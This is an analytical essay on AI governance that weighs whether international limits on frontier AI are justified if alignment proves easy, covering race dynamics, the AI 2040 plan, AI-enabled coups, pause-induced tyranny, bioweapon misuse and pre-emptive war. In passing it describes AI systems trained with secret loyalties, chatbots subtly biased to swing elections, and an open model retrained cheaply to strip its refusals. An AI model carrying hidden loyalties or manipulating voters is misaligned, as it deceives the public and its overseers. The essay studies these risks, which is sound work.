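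Legal liability does not completely solve this, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause an accident that does $20 trillion of damage, and a precaution would cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $200 billion to the world but only about $10 billion to the company's shareholders. If it costs $50 billion, they will not want to pay for it. Insurers could require it, but an insurer can go bankrupt too, and nobody would be left to collect a payout if the accident caused human extinction.

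Competition makes the problem worse by making caution more expensive. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that companies recover a significant part of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, an extra month of safety testing could cost a company roughly a quarter of those earnings. Ball was complaining about government delays, but a voluntary delay costs just as much. Karpf agrees with Amodei's warning about a "race to the bottom" and notes that Anthropic itself boasts of a potential $30 trillion market.

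According to The AI Daily Brief, the most common complaint about the AI workers' pacing letter was that the signatories could slow down by themselves. This is a fair test of sincerity, but it doesn't account for the companies' prisoner's dilemma. Even if four companies take care, that doesn't make a careless fifth company's system safe.

Decker accepts that some companies would take more risks than others, and treats this as a reason not to delay. He thinks today's leaders are at least reasonably concerned about safety, so slowing them down would let less careful rivals catch up. He would prefer a monopoly. But this argument gives up the claim that the market makes developers careful in general, and relies instead on a few companies' character and their ability to stay ahead. As a reader pointed out, it also does not apply to AI 2040, which would slow every developer at once. The argument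 is strong against a slowdown that binds only the leaders, or an agreement that some countries refuse to join.

Congress could bind every American developer, so weak incentives alone do not justify a treaty. The case for international rules depends either on foreign developers being close enough to the frontier to make domestic rules too costly or ineffective, or on harms that cross borders, which national law handles badly.

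### What binding limits would cost

Delay could be very expensive even if AI never extends anyone's life. Jones notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and thinks AI might eventually raise growth above 5%. If a limit delayed a rise from 2% to 5% by two years, incomes in every later year would be about 6% lower than without the delay. Jones, who has since taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, does not expect this acceleration soon. In his model, the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the whole economy, so faster progress on other tasks achieves little until AI can do these too, which may take decades.

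This makes it uncertain how much economic benefit would be lost in a short delay. Cowen argues that AI will spread slowly. If so, companies and governments could spend years learning to use the AI they already have, even if nobody trained a more capable model. His argument therefore weakens the economic case against a temporary limit on training more capable models. But if only those models can do the tasks that limit progress elsewhere, a limit would postpone the largest gains.

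Monitoring is a more serious objection to AI 2040 in particular. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that governments would have physical access to readable text from nearly all AI use. The plan promises some users zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no record of what they type. But it eventually allows 100 billion H100-equivalent chips to run without that promise and only 100,000 with it in full, so about one chip in a million would be fully private. If people come to use AI for business, politics and personal advice, a government could read almost everything that matters. The critic also sees little that would make either government keep the promise.

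The critique's second objection is to how the two governments would settle disputes. Under AI 2040, the United States and China could each destroy the other's AI chips, but would lose their own by doing so. In one of the plan's scenarios, they disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and their presidents bargain, threaten and shout until one gives way. The critic thinks governments would hesitate to give a rival this much power over their economies without better procedures for resolving disagreements. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also destroy everyone's chips just to weaken its rival.

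One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than none, and that surveillance would be worse if the race continued with fewer companies and less public scrutiny. He thought the plan would still work if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on advanced open-weight models. If he is right, much of the intrusion is avoidable. Binding limits less ambitious than AI 2040's would need less intrusion anyway, because inspectors can count chips or check for large training runs without reading anybody's conversations.

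Some critics say that limits would hurt competition by protecting the leading companies. The AI Daily Brief reports that Adam Thierer called it outrageous for America's two leading laboratories to ask for global pacing constraints on the whole industry. Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warns in Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) that safety rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. The danger is real when rules carry fixed costs. Paperwork that costs $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but twice the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million.

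A limit that applies only to the largest training runs would spare nearly all start-ups. It might even help the leaders' rivals, as Decker fears, because a ceiling on capability would stop the leaders while letting everyone below it keep improving. Critics therefore cannot object that the same limit would both let rivals catch up and keep them out. A treaty's effect on competition depends on whether it uses expensive licences, which tend to keep competitors out, or ceilings, which tend to let them catch up.

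The last drawback is losing ground to authoritarian states. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes this objection to Amodei's proposal. It applies most clearly when one side slows down alone. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could tolerate even slowing down alone, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, that compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so a few months' lead in today's models matters less. Parrack also considers how this might fail, for example if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls on chips broke down.

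An agreement that binds both countries avoids this drawback as long as neither can cheat on a large scale. But China may not want one. According to the critique of AI 2040, a rising power with strengths in batteries, robots and electricity probably wouldn't accept such an invasive deal just because its AI models were eight months behind.

Amodei shares the fear of losing ground. On 30 November 2026 he wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that he believed AI could be built safely. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead is far shorter, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. If alignment needs only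 a year or two of extra work, the United States might be able to do it while staying ahead, so the fear of China counts against international limits. That fear becomes a reason to negotiate limits if the work would take ten years.

Buterin suggests a deal that people could make despite these disagreements. They could agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an extremely severe pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur by a certain date. Those who think AI is under control should find this easy to accept, since they expect the signs never to appear. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the bargain, because people have crossed earlier red lines with little hesitation. The signs would also have to come early enough to act on, since the deal would be useless if the first unmistakable sign that AI is out of control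 were a failure nobody could reverse.

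## Power concentration when AI does what its owners want

If developers can control advanced AI, it matters a great deal who controls the developers. An AI system that reliably does what its owner wants can serve as a workforce, police force and army that never refuse an order. The easier alignment is, the sooner someone will have such a system and the more they can rely on it.

Suppose a superintelligence that obeys its owners has a 20% chance of leading to lasting rule by a small group. If the risk of misalignment is 60%, the overall chance of such rule is 8%, because a misaligned system would not obey the group either. If the risk of misalignment is 5%, that chance rises to 19%. The total risk from misalignment and power concentration still falls from 68% to 24%, but power concentration now makes up about four-fifths of it, up from about an eighth. The real shift may be larger, because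 a would-be dictator has more reason to attempt a coup if he expects the AI to obey him.

### From obedient AI to lasting rule

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Most coups need help from many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, but obedient AI would do none of these things. *Liberty by Design up to speed version* warns that if America automates its military and executive branch without strengthening its checks and balances, its people may never be free again. It advises designing those checks on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

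*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers loyal to an organisation's leaders instead of to the law, secret loyalties trained into an AI system, and exclusive access to the most capable AI.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI could arise without anyone planning a coup. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that more capable AI has needed ever larger data centres, so the few organisations that can afford them might capture all the economic value. A company that uses its best systems to speed up its own research could also pull ahead before the public has anything comparable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2040, complains in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would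 be much better for the world if they automated those jobs last.

*Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* argues that the people in charge of AI projects will want AI that follows their instructions, even if they could align it with everyone's values. Following instructions seems safer, because the owner can watch the system develop and tell it to shut down if it misunderstands something. It also appeals more to people in charge, because they tend to like power, and those who don't soon lose it to others who do. Today's chatbots refuse many requests from customers, but this offers little protection against their owners, who can retrain them.

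A company with loyal AI systems could start gaining power without violence. Kokotajlo worries that one to three companies could take over most jobs and choose the values of their AI in secret, and that a subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections without anyone noticing. If a chatbot moved one voter in a hundred from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by two percentage points, which is enough to decide many close elections. A head of state might not need to build any AI, because the government could tell a company that it is taking over the key decisions about the company's AI for national security reasons.

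Obedient AI could also make a new ruler very hard to remove. Most governments need their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives ordinary people some influence even in a dictatorship. Kokotajlo fears that if AI and robots replaced them, governments would have less reason to care about people who were "just mouths to feed". Rebellion would also be harder, because AI police would never change sides.

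It is less clear whether a state could extend its control to the whole world. Rendall and colleagues think a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy under one of them. Some analysts they cite worry that AI could find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, and others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If the doubters are right that no state could dominate the world this way, obedient AI could still help many dictators stay in power at home.

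### The fear that an agreement would create a tyranny

Some people who fear concentrated power conclude that international limits on AI would be especially dangerous. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), Nora Belrose argued that a global pause would probably fail, and that if it succeeded, the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Buterin takes seriously the danger that AI kills everyone, but he also worries that giving one organisation all the power to prevent this would create a Big Brother that nobody could escape.

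Matthew Barnett gives the most detailed version of the argument in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He thinks enforcing a long pause would probably take a world government, and perhaps a war against countries that refused to join, because any country that broke the pause might become enormously rich. The government would also have to watch more and more people, because training AI keeps getting cheaper. Barnett reports that the price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, and that in one field of AI, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result about every nine months.

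If a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today and both trends continue, it would cost about $2.5 million after five years and about $6,000 after ten. Inspectors could at first watch a few hundred data centres, but would eventually have to watch almost everyone with a computer. A ban on algorithm research, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, could slow this down, but governments would then have to monitor what scientists write and say to each other. Barnett concludes, though he calls this uncertain, that only a global police state could plausibly keep a pause going for more than a few decades. He also expects the distrust and corruption of such a state to outlast the pause, much as communist rule still affects how people vote in eastern Germany.

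Carlsmith supports restraint but shares much of this concern. His most salient worry about efforts to restrain AI is that they could concentrate power. He thinks the surveillance needed to stop all secret research on algorithms would be much more frightening than monitoring chips. But he thinks a large coalition could prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years by limiting compute alone, partly because a pause would slow the research that reduces the compute needed for training.

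The risk of tyranny therefore depends heavily on how long an agreement has to last. Inspectors can mostly confine themselves to data centres if researchers need two extra years to solve alignment, but Barnett's argument is much stronger if they need thirty. People who think alignment is easy have the least reason to accept a police state, and they also don't need an agreement that would require one.

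An inspection regime is also very different from a world government. Treaties already allow inspectors to visit nuclear sites and chemical plants without giving them power to rule the countries involved. Belrose replies that the comparison with chemical weapons fails because AI would be far more useful, so states would have much stronger reasons to cheat. Carlsmith agrees that controlling AI might require a more elaborate and intrusive system than any existing treaty.

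A pause could also concentrate power when it ends. Belrose points out that if chips keep improving during a pause, developers could suddenly train much more powerful systems once it is over. At the rate of improvement she uses, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause. Whoever moved first might then gain a large lead. An agreement that also limited the supply of chips would reduce this danger but require more control over the chip industry.

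### The fear that a race would create one anyway

*AI 2040* argues that the race itself would probably concentrate power. Even if companies align their systems, it predicts that a tiny group, or possibly one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Some of the plans these systems offered their owners would amount to taking over the world. The paper suggests that the heads of the leading companies understand this and keep racing because each thinks he would use the power better than his rivals. Kokotajlo ranks power concentration as the second most serious problem with superintelligence, after loss of control.

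This argument depends on a small lead becoming a large advantage. Its proponents don't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead, but if AI were doing most AI research, a lead of a few months might be enough to build something no rival could resist. Belrose expects AI to improve gradually unless a pause interferes. If she is right, several companies and countries would probably have similar systems at any given time, and each could use its own AI to defend itself.

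Garriga-Alonso is optimistic about alignment partly because AI improves gradually. Gradual improvement is also a reason to expect rivals to stay level, so an optimist of this kind can worry less about the race without contradiction. But someone who thinks alignment is easy only because AI is very obedient has no such reason, and obedience makes a lead more valuable to anyone who gets one.

The two sides can easily fail to address each other's concerns. Belrose warns that a global authority might abuse its power. This doesn't show that companies and governments would have less power to abuse without one. AI 2040 warns that an unregulated race is dangerous, but many agreements could make the danger worse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that regulating AI models themselves could create a power imbalance severe enough to destroy society. The size of this danger depends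 on what an agreement allows each party to do.

### Which agreements concentrate power most

An authority that can only approve or stop AI projects has much less power than one that builds the AI. Carlsmith compares such an authority to the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft but doesn't make them, while several manufacturers stay in business. A similar body for AI could still abuse its power by approving its friends' projects and delaying their rivals', but it would have no superintelligence of its own. If one joint project built the world's only advanced AI, whoever captured the project would gain control of all of that AI at once.

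These powers are hard to keep apart internationally. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve a new system. The body's staff may need to know exactly how American engineers built the system to judge whether it is safe, and some of the staff may secretly work for China. Carlsmith expects the US government to assume that its secrets would leak immediately. The two countries could avoid this problem by sharing all their research, perhaps in a single project, or one dominant country could decide for everybody. A single project or a dominant country would concentrate power, though sharing research doesn't by itself.

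A body that never approves anything does not need to see these secrets. But the agreement would then have no clear way to end, and it would need more surveillance the longer it lasted.

The power to enforce an agreement can also be dangerous. Carlsmith describes a strategy that Amodei proposed in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with countries that cooperated. The coalition could use the same power to stop dangerous AI projects elsewhere. Plans like this especially worry Carlsmith, even with a democracy in charge. A state strong enough to shut down every dangerous project could also force other countries to accept any other demand.

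If an agreement instead leaves the United States and China roughly level, each can threaten to resume development if the other abuses its position. But this threat protects governments better than it protects people. The two countries might agree to dominate everyone else together. Each could also use its existing AI against its own citizens, since searching millions of messages for signs of dissent doesn't require superintelligence.

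An agreement could spread power more widely than a race would. Suppose two companies are a year ahead of ten others. If both leaders have to wait a year, the others can catch up, but if only one has to wait, the other ends the year alone in front. AI 2040's plan is meant to let others catch up, partly to spread power across more companies and countries. Each country would regulate its own companies and check what other countries were doing, with no single global regulator.

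The critique of *AI 2040* objects to how much the plan would let governments see, but welcomes the idea of giving the public AI about as capable as what insiders have. Such broad access could let more people misuse powerful systems. Kokotajlo thinks most such misuse is manageable, except with biological weapons, where attackers may have the advantage over defenders.

### Safeguards and their limits

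Carlsmith suggests several ways to make an international authority harder to abuse, including a sunset clause, which would end the authority's powers on a fixed date unless governments renewed them. Barnett cautions that temporary restrictions can become lasting ones. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Other moratoriums have ended quickly, such as the one researchers adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms. But Barnett doubts that developers could prove AI safe within decades if governments required such proof before ending a pause.

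Sunset clauses also work much better for inspectors than for an authority that builds AI. Inspectors lose most of their power when their mandate expires and countries stop letting them in. A project that had built the world's only superintelligence would still have it after its mandate expired, and could ignore the deadline.

Carlsmith also suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies. Suppose three bodies must all agree before anyone can use a dangerous power, and each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would abuse it. The chance that all three do is only 0.1%. But the chance that at least one does is 27%, and one is enough to block a decision that the world urgently needs. The bodies must also be independent of one another. If all three relied on advice from the same AI model, one secret loyalty in that model could corrupt them all.

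Transparency would help people find such loyalties. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies should have to disclose the values they train into AI, much as food companies have to list ingredients. These disclosures would leave out any loyalty that somebody had added secretly, so outside experts would also need to test the systems. Davidson and his co-authors recommend such audits and want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups. These measures are useful against a rogue employee or an ambitious politician, but less useful against someone who controls both the training and the audits.

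Safeguards don't need to last forever if the dangerous power is temporary. If an institution with an obedient superintelligence has a 1% chance each year of falling to a dictator who could never lose power, the total chance is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. *Fear of centralized power vs. fear of misaligned AGI* therefore expresses the hope that a democracy or an international consortium could hold this power just long enough for people to decide how to align AI with everyone's values. This would work only if whoever held the power were then willing to give it up.

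### Comparing the dangers

Whether an agreement is worth these risks depends partly on how hard alignment is. The table uses invented figures to compare a race with two kinds of agreement. A limited agreement makes all the leading developers slow down for a few years and leaves them roughly level. A global authority enforces a ban for decades. If AI stays under control, the chance of lasting tyranny is 20% after a race, 10% under the limited agreement and 30% under the global authority. For simplicity, the table treats tyranny and a catastrophe from misaligned AI as equally bad.

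| | Risk from misalignment if alignment is easy | Total risk | Risk from misalignment if alignment is hard | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 24% | 60% | 68% |
| Limited agreement | 3% | 13% | 50% | 55% |
| Global authority | 1% | 31% | 20% | 44% |

With these figures, the global authority is the worst choice if alignment is easy and the best if it is hard. The limited agreement is better than a race in both cases. Barnett's position on a global authority is close to this. He would accept a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence was anywhere near strong enough.

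For someone who thinks alignment is easy, most of the benefit of the limited agreement comes from reducing the risk of tyranny from 20% to 10%. If a race had only a 5% chance of leading to tyranny, its total risk would be about 10%, making it safer than the agreement. Easy alignment is therefore a strong argument against a world authority or a single project with a monopoly on AI. An agreement that keeps rivals level may still be well worth having if a race would otherwise put one of them far ahead.

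## Reasons for binding rules that do not assume alignment is hard

Someone optimistic about alignment may have reasons besides concentrated power to want an international agreement. These reasons bear on a claim behind much of the debate, that binding international rules on AI (obligations between states that are meant to be verified and enforced) are justified only if alignment is hard. The claim is false if even one such rule would be justified in a world where every AI system does what its developers intend.

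Few people defend the whole claim. Decker comes close when he says that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one" and rejects a treaty to delay AI. But a treaty might help prevent the catastrophe he does fear, people using AI against other people. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024), by Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke, comes close for one kind of rule, a global moratorium, which it finds potentially necessary if alignment is very hard or extremely little time is left. It favours cooperative development when alignment is easier and there is more time, so it doesn't treat easy alignment as a reason for countries to act alone. Belrose's objection in *AI pause will likely backfire*, that enforcing a pause could lead to tyranny, applies however hard alignment is. People more often assume the claim than argue for it, for example when they respond to a proposed treaty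 by saying that AI is under control.

The claim holds only if each of the other harms from AI is minor, stays within one country, or can be handled by national law and defences as well as by a treaty. The table applies these tests to six potentially grave harms.

| Harm | Would it happen with obedient AI? | Does it cross borders? | Would a binding rule beat national law and defence? | Rule it supports |
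|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Checks on DNA orders and limits on publishing dangerous models |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Partly | Sharing of newly found software flaws |
| Pre-emptive attack on a rival | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inspections and limits that stop either side getting far ahead |
| AI in nuclear decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if countries can check it | Human control of launches |
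| Gradual loss of human influence | Yes | Through competition | Perhaps | A limit on speed |
| Mass unemployment | Yes | Partly | Mostly not | Sharing of tax revenue |

### Nielsen's argument and the danger of misuse

Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it confers, whoever directs it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it. A system that did so would be following its user's instructions, so this danger does not depend on anyone losing control of it.

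Training AI systems to refuse harmful requests works only if everyone who controls a sufficiently capable system wants it to refuse. Nielsen expects that armed forces won't accept such restrictions, and that some open-source groups will object to them on principle. Other people can remove restrictions that developers have built in. He cites a 2023 study by Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Alignment research doesn't prevent this, since the retrained model is aligned with its new owner.

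Some people would want such a weapon. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and some of its members were trained scientists. Nielsen quotes a historian who says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen worries that AI would give groups like this the competence they have mostly lacked.

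Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that society will defend itself in other ways. Governments can control laboratory equipment, companies can screen DNA orders, police can watch dangerous groups, and AI can help with all of this. He agrees that dealing with problems as they arise has worked for thousands of inventions, but doubts that it will keep working if AI's abilities jump faster than institutions can adapt, or if attack is much cheaper than defence. Fire is an everyday example of that imbalance. Anyone can start one for free, yet in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fire.

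The case for a treaty doesn't depend on whether there is a cheap and easy way to kill nearly everyone, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". A virus that killed fifty million people would leave most of humanity alive, but preventing it would still be worth a great deal of effort. Nobody knows of a recipe for ruin, and Nielsen admits that he can't prove one exists. An acquaintance he respects thinks it extremely unlikely that one does.

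Sceptics who trust society to adapt may also have to accept binding treaties. Nielsen's imagined sceptic cites two of them, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, as successful responses to earlier dangers. The Montreal Protocol also shows that a binding rule can be narrow, since it phased out particular chemicals and left people free to make refrigerators with others.

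A country's own laws cannot fully protect it from biological attack. Suppose companies in 40 countries make DNA to order, and 38 of those countries require them to check orders for dangerous sequences. An attacker can order from one of the other two, and the resulting disease could spread to all 40. Open-weight models pose the same problem. If the United States banned the publication of models that could help someone build a pandemic virus, a Chinese company could still publish one, and nobody could recall the copies.

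The danger therefore supports two fairly narrow rules, one requiring checks on DNA orders everywhere and another forbidding anyone to publish the weights of models that fail an agreed biological test. Other countries would easily notice a breach of the second rule, because the weights would be public. Neither rule would stop a government's secret weapons programme. As Carlsmith notes, the Soviet Union ran a huge one for years despite the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective way to verify compliance. A drawback of the second rule is that outsiders can test open models more thoroughly, which is why Nielsen somewhat reluctantly favours open frontier models.

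The case for a treaty is weaker for cyberattacks, even though they cross borders easily and police often can't arrest the attackers. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, while a vaccine has to be manufactured, shipped and injected. The AI that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. This supports requiring that newly discovered flaws be shared more than it supports limiting AI. States could also promise not to attack one another's power grids or hospitals, but this would be hard to enforce because attackers can hide who they are.

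### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that the prospect of a rival's superintelligence could lead states to attack one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite them, explain that a country has a reason to strike first if it believes advanced AI would let its rival dominate it. The rival could promise not to use its advantage, but it may be unable to make that promise credible.

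Suppose two equal countries share influence worth 1 in total, so each has 0.5. If one gets a decisive lead in AI, the other will be left with 0.1. A war now would give each side an even chance of winning everything, but each would lose 0.2 in the fighting, so war is worth 0.3 to each on average. The country that fears falling behind does better to fight than to wait if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 50%. Suppose it could instead sabotage its rival's data centres, lose only 0.05 and remain level. Sabotage is then better than waiting if that chance is above 12.5%.

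Neither calculation assumes that anyone will lose control of AI. A country that expected its rival to lose control would have even more reason to attack. But easy alignment would not reassure a country, because an obedient system is what its rival would need to dominate it.

*Alignment is not enough* describes the same problem from the winner's side. It imagines a company, Onus, that announces an AI certified as aligned and able to do any valuable computer work as well as a person. Other governments, terrorists and competing companies would have reason to steal it, and Onus's own government might seize it in the name of national security. The essay suggests giving control to a council of major states, each holding part of a digital key, so that they could use the system only by unanimous agreement. The members would probably approve cancer research but rarely military uses. Such a council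 would greatly reduce the fear of domination, but it would have the dangers of any institution that controls the most powerful AI.

According to Carlsmith, Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that countries will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. An advantage of this approach is that it needs no treaty, because it grows out of existing rivalries. Carlsmith thinks it looks dangerously unstable, since it depends on countries being unable to protect their projects. A sabotaged country might also retaliate.

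A less demanding agreement might be enough if a small lead in AI is harmless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine ranking AI systems by capability, where a country with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15 but be unable to dominate one with level 29. If so, an agreement would only have to prevent very large leads, and both countries could keep improving their AI.

Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, so some danger would remain even if Fearon is right to doubt that AI could ever defeat a nuclear power. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. Inspections could help. In the example above, a country that lowered its estimated chance of being dominated from 60% to 30% after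 an inspection would no longer gain from war. It would still gain from sabotage unless the inspections were good enough, or the limits strict enough, to bring its estimate below 12.5%.

Military rivalry is probably the clearest reason for binding international rules that doesn't depend on alignment being hard. Carlsmith thinks that even countries unconvinced by the risk of misalignment would plausibly have reason to join an agreement restraining AI, since it could stop one of them from making a bid for military supremacy or another from starting a war to prevent it. A national law can't solve this problem, because the country that passed it could repeal it at any time, and its rival knows this.

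### AI in nuclear and other military decisions

The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if an attack killed its leaders. Several countries have recently given assurances that people will remain in control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues are not sure that every nuclear power would keep people in control. Weaker states that are losing ground might find automation especially appealing. A race would also speed up other kinds of military AI, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis.

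Obedience does little to prevent a mistaken nuclear launch. Suppose a government orders an AI system to launch its nuclear missiles if sensors detect an incoming attack. If the sensors are wrong, or a hacker has fed them false data, an obedient system will start a nuclear war by following its orders. AI could make better decisions than frightened and exhausted people, but Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne's view that an AI system built to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

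Military AI could cause a nuclear war even if people made every launch decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how large numbers of small autonomous drones could do so much damage, without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, that the victim threatened to escalate. Drones might also threaten the command systems a country needs to retaliate, and the country might fire early for fear of losing them.

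A rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons would take away almost none of AI's benefits. Each country could adopt it alone, but would remain in danger from another country's automated system, so a treaty would be better. However, compliance would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't easily tell whether a command system waits for a human decision, and its owner could change the software after they left. Such a treaty might still be worth signing, because few leaders want to hand their own arsenal to a machine. But until someone finds a way to verify compliance, it would be closer to a promise than to a binding rule.

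### Losing influence and work to obedient AI

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describe a slower danger that could arise even if every AI system does what its user wants. Competition pushes people to rely on AI for more and more decisions, because a company that waits for its managers to approve each decision loses business to one that lets AI decide at once. Governments and armies face similar pressure. Eventually the economy and the state may stop responding to what people want.

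A country could require people to keep making the important decisions, but it might fall behind countries that let AI make them. If this lowered its growth from 3% a year to 2%, its economy would be about 25% smaller after 30 years. Many voters might accept that. If AI allowed growth of 10% and the country stayed at 3%, its economy would be about 86% smaller after 30 years, and it might be unable to defend itself. The case for countries acting together is therefore much stronger if AI greatly increases growth than if it increases growth slightly.

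It is much less clear what a treaty would forbid, since each step is voluntary and usually useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise that laws, public debate and culture take time to adapt, so an agreed limit on the speed of AI development may be the most natural rule. They list another danger that also supports such a limit, in which AI disrupts one part of society after another until several break down together. But both dangers are hard to measure, and a government could reasonably want more evidence that people were losing influence before giving up much growth to prevent that loss.

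Unemployment is the weakest of these reasons. Scher and colleagues list mass unemployment caused by AI among the problems a halt would address, and obedient AI would certainly be good at replacing workers. But a government can tax the companies that gain and support the people who lose their jobs without an international agreement.

Some countries may lose income to AI and be unable to tax those who gain from it. Suppose call centres in one country earn $10 billion a year from foreign customers, who then switch to an American company's AI for $2 billion. The workers lose their wages, the customers save $8 billion, and the American company earns $2 billion. The workers' government can't easily tax the savings or the company's earnings. This is a reason for an agreement on sharing tax revenue, but a weak one for stopping anyone from training better models. There is some precedent for a tax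 agreement, as more than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%.

### Could obedient AI solve these problems itself?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that, even if alignment is easy, better AI alone could keep dangerous people from getting it or settle the conflict between the United States and China. An optimist may expect people to solve such remaining problems by asking their obedient AI to design vaccines, repair software and suggest compromises between rival governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this would help. But each government's AI would serve that government, so obedient AIs would continue the conflict.

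*Alignment is not enough* considers what would happen if Onus asked its AI to decide who should control it. Many people would distrust a plan that came from the company or its AI. If they refused to cooperate, Onus could carry out the plan only by deceiving or threatening them. AI might well help draft an agreement, and Rendall and colleagues think it could help monitor one, but governments would still have to make the agreement.

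Nielsen goes further and argues that progress on alignment can bring these dangers closer. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which helped make it popular, and its success helped start the race to superintelligence. He thinks better alignment will keep making AI more attractive to customers and investors, while the world's defences against misuse improve much more slowly. He agrees that a superintelligence must be aligned to be safe, so he doesn't think researchers should abandon alignment. But he argues that companies will pay for alignment anyway, while far too few people work on institutions and defences. He admits that he has no complete plan for either.

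### Why these reasons rarely justify a halt

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues write that a halt would also be an effective tool against misuse, war and mass unemployment, so people who aren't worried about misalignment may still support one. But they think humanity could probably survive those other harms, and say their proposal is mainly a response to misalignment.

A halt is a very wasteful way to prevent misuse if a narrower rule would prevent most of it. Suppose misuse carries a 3% risk of catastrophe. A narrow rule would remove 60% of that risk and cause losses equal to 0.05% of those from a catastrophe, while a halt would remove 80% and cause losses equal to 2%. The table shows each rule's net benefit, first for misuse alone and then with an added 20% risk from misalignment, half of which the halt would remove.

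| | Misuse only | Misuse and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Halt | 0.4% | 10.4% |

For someone worried only about misuse, the halt is better than no rule but much worse than the narrow rule. The halt becomes the better choice only when misalignment adds enough to the danger. This fits MIRI's statement, since an optimist could support a halt if the only alternative were no rule, but would usually have something better to ask for.

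A halt could also make some of these problems worse. Carlsmith guesses that, on the whole, AI's other risks strengthen the case for restraint. But he warns people who want restraint because of misalignment not to assume that it helps similarly with every other risk. His main example is concentrated power. War may be another, since he notes that enforcing restraint with threats or attacks raises the risk of war between great powers. A country that bombed a forbidden data centre to uphold a halt might start the war that other supporters of the halt had hoped to avoid. A halt would also do nothing about dangerous models that people had already downloaded, and it might delay the AI that defenders needed against them.

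The claim that binding international rules are justified only if alignment is hard is therefore false. The danger of pre-emptive attack is enough to refute it, and biological misuse is a second strong counterexample. It is much more plausible that a halt is hard to justify unless alignment is hard, but even that could be wrong if rules short of a halt did not work. For instance, if determined attackers could always get hold of a dangerous model and no defence against engineered viruses was good enough, preventing anyone from building such models might be the only protection left, even if every model followed instructions exactly.

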